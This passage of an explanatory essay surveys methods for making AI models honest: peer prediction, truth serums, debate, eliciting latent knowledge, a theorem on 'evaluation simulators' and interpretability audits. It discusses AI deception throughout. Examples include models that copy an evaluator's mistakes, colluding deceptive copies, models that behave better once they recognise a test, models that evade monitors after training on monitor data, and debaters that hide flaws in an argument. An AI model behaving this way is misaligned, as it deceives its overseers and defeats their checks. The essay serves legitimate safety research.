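Both methods make honesty a best response only if the others are honest, and both have other equilibria. Under peer prediction, two reviewers who always say "good" each have a Brier loss of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 if they are honest. Miller and colleagues point out that the website can make the payments add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't gain by colluding, though some members might still gain at the others' expense. Under the Bayesian truth serum, everyone scores zero if they all give the same answer and predict that they will.

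If the website asks about many products, it can pay honest reviewers more than those who always give the same answer. It can pay for agreement on the same product and subtract the rate of agreement on different products. Honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same product and 61.5% of the time on different products, which leaves 6.5 points. Reviewers who always say "good" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing, although their strategy is still an equilibrium.

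*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends this idea to questions with more than two answers. It proves that no strategy earns more than honesty, and that strategies that ignore the evidence earn strictly less. The designer can estimate the necessary statistics from the reports themselves, but the guarantee then holds only up to a small error.

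Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, describes payments that make honesty a best choice whatever the other person does. They measure how much information two people's reports carry about each other, which neither person can increase by distorting their own. One such measure, from Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), uses a determinant. Two honest reviewers both say "good" about 58% of products, both say "bad" about 10%, and disagree in each direction about 16%. The determinant of this table is

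0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.032.

If one reviewer flips a random fifth of their answers, the determinant falls to 60% of its previous value, whatever the other reviewer does. If the first reviewer always says "good", the determinant falls to zero.

These results assume that the tasks are independent and similar, so that two people's impressions are related in the same way on every task. They also don't rule out relabelling. If both reviewers say "good" for bad products and "bad" for good ones, the pattern of agreement is the same and they are paid the same amount. The website could detect this by checking a handful of products.

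A shared clue that takes no effort to see is a more serious problem. Suppose half the products come in expensive packaging, and both reviewers call only those products good. They now agree about every product, but about only half of the mismatched pairs, so they earn 50 points instead of 6.5. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that nobody has such a clue. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016), which allows for different types of task, explicitly assumes that someone who makes no effort knows only what type of task it is.

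Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that checking a few reports is better than relying on peer prediction. They compared many peer-prediction methods with a simple alternative, in which a trusted evaluator checks some reports and the rest earn a fixed reward. The alternative gave stronger guarantees with fewer checks. The reward for a checked report still has to be a proper score, because in this example a product that looks bad to a reviewer is usually good.

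### Language models as peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the website with a small language model. The small model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer to the same question. The model whose answer it read receives a score equal to the increase in the logarithm of that probability. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, as long as there are many models and many graders from the same population.

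To test the method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the grader had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

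Surprisingly, larger graders were often worse at peer prediction. These are the correlations between an answer's score and whether it was right:

| Grader's parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong grader can work out the answer by itself, so an honest hint helps it less. That could explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. The correlations are low partly because the scores are continuous while an answer is either right or wrong. When Qiu and colleagues averaged results by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

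The theorems don't cover collusion either. In a test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter grader, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones when two or more were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter grader, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to agree with users against its own judgment. After a user stated an opinion, they sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question from a single model. Each response gave an answer and predicted how people would answer, and the truth serum supplied the reward. Training reduced the share of answers changed by the user's opinion from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under this pressure from 80% to 93%. It used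 no correct answers, but it took about 80 times as much computation as two methods that used correct answers and worked about as well.

It isn't clear that Prelec's theorem explains this success. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, although that reward doesn't depend on a response's own answer. A variant of the truth serum with stronger guarantees for small groups didn't help. On the same test, the original version didn't significantly improve three of the five models that Mytsyk and colleagues tried.

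Language models also learn from much of the same text, and they make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested numerical estimates and found an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors, or about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme cases. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

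Peer prediction still elicits honest reports when every model believes the same falsehood, though those reports are false. A model has an incentive to lie when it knows better than its peers. Suppose a model knows that the answer to a four-option question is B, and that 80% of other models will say A and the rest will say B. If each letter is correct equally often, a reward for agreement above the usual rate gives the model 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 for saying A and 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 for saying B. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem with "yes-men", employees who know what the boss thinks.

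The Bayesian truth serum can reward a model that is right when most of the group is wrong. If the models that answer A predict that only 5% of the group will answer B, while those that answer B predict 20%, then B scores 1.11 and A scores −0.14. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions, so there was often a correct minority to reward. But the method would help only if those models could also predict the others' mistakes. Copies of a single model all have the same knowledge, so no minority among them is better informed than the rest.

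### Debate

Debate still requires some checking, but much less than a full review. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer in a zero-sum game, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides who wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and a second claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, and the second challenges a step that relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up. If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

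Debate rewards answers that survive attack, so it encourages true answers more directly than honest ones. A debater that believes something it can't defend may do better by saying something else.

The original proof assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that the honest side can win with little more effort than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce.

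Debaters can avoid writing out a whole argument by breaking it down only where they disagree, but this works only if the opponent can find the flawed step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people could make arguments with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can quickly prove that a factor exists, but finding the right range may be as hard as factoring the number. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but the opponent can't show the judge where.

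Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) let the opponent express this uncertainty. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives probabilities for them. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. A dishonest prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. Under the theorem, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the average gain from wrong answers close to zero.

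The honest prover must also be able to win, which requires it to know the answers to all its smaller claims and to have a stable argument. An argument is stable if, for some modest number ρ, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose the prover claims that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. The claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, and the probability of that is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, it may lose.

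Any argument is stable if we set ρ equal to the number of smaller claims per round, so the condition matters only when ρ is lower than that. Raising ρ can shrink the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which can be as low as 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the reward can be as low as 1/4,096. The estimator's error has to be smaller than this reward, and the bound on its effort grows with the square of the precision. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims, and is about 84 million times higher for ten per round than for two. Since ρ can be far below the number of smaller claims only when there are many of them, it is hard to reduce both the precision needed and the number of claims.

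The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only on average and uses a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier work. In that equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change people's views about whether hidden flaws are a problem.

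Experiments suggest that how well debate works depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. Debate helped the people, especially those who were less confident. For weaker models acting as judges, the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a drop in accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which debate worked better than the other methods tested at a fixed gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

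A judge can also reach the wrong conclusion even when every statement in the debate is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can influence how the judge interprets accurate evidence by choosing how to frame it. For example, if a drug raises a risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a debater who says only that the drug doubles the risk has told no lie for the opponent to expose.

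## Can training on correct answers guarantee an honest model?

Debate and peer prediction are meant to reward honesty on questions the evaluator can't check. A developer could instead train a model only on questions the evaluator can check, and hope that it stays honest on the rest. But when the evaluator is right, a model gets full reward either by giving its own view or by saying what the evaluator would think.

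*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence that leads to footage people like. But some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only by taking the picture into account, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone, even though the people watching the footage don't.

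The developer therefore adds a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal activity as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developer trains it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues worry about which of two methods it will learn. A "direct translator" puts the information in that internal activity into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both get every training question right, but if the diamond is gone and the footage convinces people it is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

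*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a more everyday example. Suppose a developer rewards a language model for denying that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The model might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to dismiss everything as superstition, including the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket. A training example about electric shocks would rule out the second possibility. But if every label matches what the evaluator believes, no training example can rule out that the model has learned to say what the evaluator believes.

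### A definition of honesty

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect circles (facts), squares (decisions) and diamonds (rewards). An arrow from a fact to a decision means the decision maker can see that fact.

In the main example, an AI weather reporter answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to each of them. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the measurement. They can't check an answer about sunshine this way because sunshine is latent for them, meaning that they can't observe it directly, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.

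An AI may know more about a latent fact than the people overseeing it, even when both have the same data. For example, a drone and its operator might both receive the drone's laser scans, but perhaps only the drone can turn them into shapes and distances.

A separate diagram represents how the AI believes the world works. An answer is honest if no other answer is more probable according to that diagram and the AI's observations. If the weather reporter gives sunshine a 60% chance, and rain and fog 20% each, "The sun is shining" is an honest answer.

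This definition doesn't require the AI to mention its doubts. A language model could honestly give a stranger's birthday as 3 July if it considered no other date more likely. Friedl and colleagues treat each question as a request for a best guess and accept that a request for probabilities would need a different definition.

### When honest answers are true

The paper begins with a positive result about "robustly capable" agents, which do as well as possible under every change in conditions. If the wind gauge jams at zero but the reward still depends on the real wind, a robustly capable weather reporter would stop trusting the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Richens and Everitt had already proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent this adaptable must have an accurate causal model of the world.

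If an agent's observations settle a question and the agent is capable enough, its honest answer is therefore the true one. For example, if its probabilities are within 0.1 of the correct ones, it gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.9, so its best guess is right.

That condition is stricter than it sounds. Friedl and colleagues prove that the most likely answer is almost always correct exactly when the observations leave no doubt about the answer. Temperature, rainfall and wind, for example, will often leave some doubt about sunshine. The theorem also doesn't apply when answers affect the world other than through the agent's reward, as when a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts.

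If the evaluator makes no mistakes, rewarding true answers makes honesty the model's best choice. This holds even when the model is unsure, because under right-or-wrong grading it has the best chance of reward if it picks the answer it considers most likely from a finite list.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The engineer misses a certain kind of timing bug in 80% of the code that contains it, and labels that code correct. A model that recognises the bug earns 0.2 on average by honestly calling the code faulty and 0.8 by calling it correct.

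Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it predicts the evaluator will accept. They use this term instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a program.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 10% of all code for no discernible reason, the honest answer still earns 0.9. A predictable weakness can be harmless too. If the engineer approved only 30% of the code with timing bugs, honesty would earn 0.7 and lying 0.3. On a yes-or-no question to which the model knows the answer, it can learn to copy the evaluator's mistakes only if it can recognise a kind of case where the evaluator is wrong more often than right.

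The theorem implies that every capable agent is dishonest on some questions, but not all. An evaluation simulator still answers honestly wherever the evaluator's judgment matches its own. Real training may also fail to find the policy with the highest reward. If the timing bug appears in one piece of code in 10,000, lying about it raises the average reward by only 0.00006, and training might never find so small an improvement.

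This is still a problem of incentives, because the reward favours a lie. Better labels would solve it.

### Perfect feedback

The paper's impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 pieces of code with simple bugs or none, and the engineer labels them all correctly. An honest model and an evaluation simulator both get a perfect score. After training, the model judges 100 pieces of code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the bugs it finds, while the evaluation simulator approves all 100.

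Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training conditions. Throughout training, the same policies are optimal for giving the true answer and for giving the evaluator's answer, so an agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere looks perfect until the conditions change. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In this example, the evaluation simulator may have correctly identified the code as faulty.

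A better scoring rule can't fix this. In the earlier theorems, some lie scored higher than the honest report, so a designer could look for a rule that removed the advantage. Here honesty already gets the highest possible reward. Replacing right-or-wrong grading with a Brier or logarithmic score would make no difference, because any rule that scores only answers gives the same score to two models that answer identically. Confession training has the same problem if the grader can recognise an honest confession only in simple cases.

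### What the theorem assumes

The most important premise is that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. To conclude that training could produce an evaluation simulator, the proof then only has to show that an evaluation simulator is one of the agents that do perfectly in training.

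The theorem therefore doesn't show how likely training is to produce a dishonest model. The chance of an honest one could be 99% or close to zero. The abstract is also broader than the theorem, since it rules out a guarantee of honesty from any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. A developer who scores only behaviour still has to choose a network design, a starting point and a training algorithm, and these choices could favour honesty. If the developer knew that they reliably did, the strategy would no longer be indifferent.

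Real training methods favour some solutions over others. But as long as nobody knows whether they favour honesty, a developer can't guarantee an honest model, and the theorem rules out only that guarantee.

Some of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The AI and the developers describe the world using the same variables, and every question has a clear meaning. Christiano and colleagues worry that an advanced system might think in terms that don't correspond neatly to human concepts such as "diamond". Then it might be unclear what an honest answer would be.

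### Favouring the honest policy

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator. One idea is to penalise complexity. To say where the diamond is, a translator only needs to find that fact in the predictor, while a human simulator needs a model of how people think. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, the rule for recognising a diamond could be longer than the model of a person, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

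Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. This fails if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute that people will see nothing wrong before it computes whether the diamond is safe. A dishonest reporter, which answers according to what people will believe, can answer at that point and so needs less computation than an honest one.

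*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares a third proposal to testing a suspected fake translator with a recording in Klingon. If the developer scrambles the predictor's internal concepts but leaves the footage alone, a direct translator should produce nonsense, while a human simulator should answer as before. But a human simulator could pass the test by memorising what the real predictor looks like and producing nonsense whenever it sees a different one.

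Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The penalty would work only if the training questions were hard enough that simulating a person's reasoning took longer than translating. They left open whether anyone could build such a training set.

They reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it. This is a sensible standard for a guarantee, but it means their counterexamples, like the impossibility theorem, don't show how often a method would fail. A modest bias towards honesty might work well in most real models.

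### Wider training

A developer can also include training cases that would fool an ordinary evaluator. For example, one engineer could plant subtle bugs that other engineers would miss, and label the code as buggy. A model that imitates an ordinary reviewer would then score worse. However, a model that imitates a reviewer thorough enough to catch any bug an engineer could plant would still score as well as an honest model. It would fail only on bugs that no engineer understands.

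AI assistants could help people understand more of those bugs. Christiano and colleagues object that explaining everything a model has learned might take far more computation than training it. The theorem still applies as long as the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere, but each improvement in the evaluator's understanding leaves fewer situations where the two policies differ. That could greatly reduce the harm, even without a guarantee.

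*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. After training, the developer asks it to act as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work, hoping that it has learned how answers change as oversight improves and will continue the pattern. But since no ideal evaluator took part in training, the data can't determine whether the model will report the truth or the opinion of a slightly more careful person.

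A model's knowledge of its evaluators may matter as much as the variety of its training. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes research in which teaching models the reasons for good behaviour, in diverse contexts, helped alignment training carry over to new situations. It also reports that training on data about monitors or evaluation design led models to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks. The second finding suggests that models use knowledge of how people check them, as an evaluation simulator would.

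### Predictors without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. This would remove one reason for dishonesty, which is that misleading people can help a system achieve its goals.

But Friedl and colleagues state that their results cover such systems too. A predictor with no goals still has to learn what people mean by "this code is correct". If it learns this from the engineer's labels, it could become an evaluation simulator without wanting approval, because predicting whether the engineer would approve the code fits the training data as well as predicting whether the code works.

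A system could instead learn about the world by predicting raw observations, without human grades. Much like the predictor in the vault, it might then contain the knowledge, but the developer would still need a reliable way to extract it.

### Reading the model's internals

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. If a developer could see that one model used its representation of the code while the other used its representation of the engineer, the developer would have a basis for choosing between them. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to provide feedback during training.

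Such methods have already revealed problems that ordinary tests missed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could differ from 8%. The tests measured misbehaviour in general rather than dishonesty, but they failed in the way the theorem allows, because good behaviour under evaluation didn't show how the model would behave elsewhere.

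*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

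This avoids the problem with the vault's reporter, because the training uses no human judgment of the answers. But the reward favours descriptions that carry enough information to rebuild the activity, whether or not they are accurate when read as ordinary English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their main findings with independent methods.

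*Split Personality Training* uses a trained honest reporter instead. The reporter was 96% accurate at detecting hidden misbehaviour that Anthropic had planted in a test model. It could often list the planted behaviours even when researchers gave it an empty conversation and asked it to talk about itself. This is encouraging evidence that honesty training can carry over to new cases. However, another model generated the training data, and the paper acknowledges that the reporter probably relies partly on shortcuts in that data.

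Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a new version of a tool for reading the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning is more reliable than earlier versions at picking out the facts the model uses on the way to an answer. They describe the work as preliminary. Such a tool might eventually show whether a model, before answering, worked out what its evaluator would think.

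According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

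These tools are better at finding dishonesty than at ruling it out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is an evaluation simulator, and uses a tool that detects 60% of evaluation simulators and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. The chance rises to 75% if the tool flags the model, but falls only to about 10% if it doesn't. The developer also has to estimate the tool's error rates from models whose behaviour is known, often because researchers planted it, and those rates may not hold for a model that became dishonest on its own.

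Using the tool's readings as a reward would let the developer distinguish between two models that give the same answers, but it would also make the tool part of the evaluator. Training could then produce an honest model, or one whose internal activity the tool misclassifies as honest, and the theorem applies again if the tool makes mistakes outside the training conditions. The developer can reduce this risk by using the tool only to audit finished models. But if they keep retraining until a model passes the audit, they are selecting for models whose dishonesty the tool can't detect.
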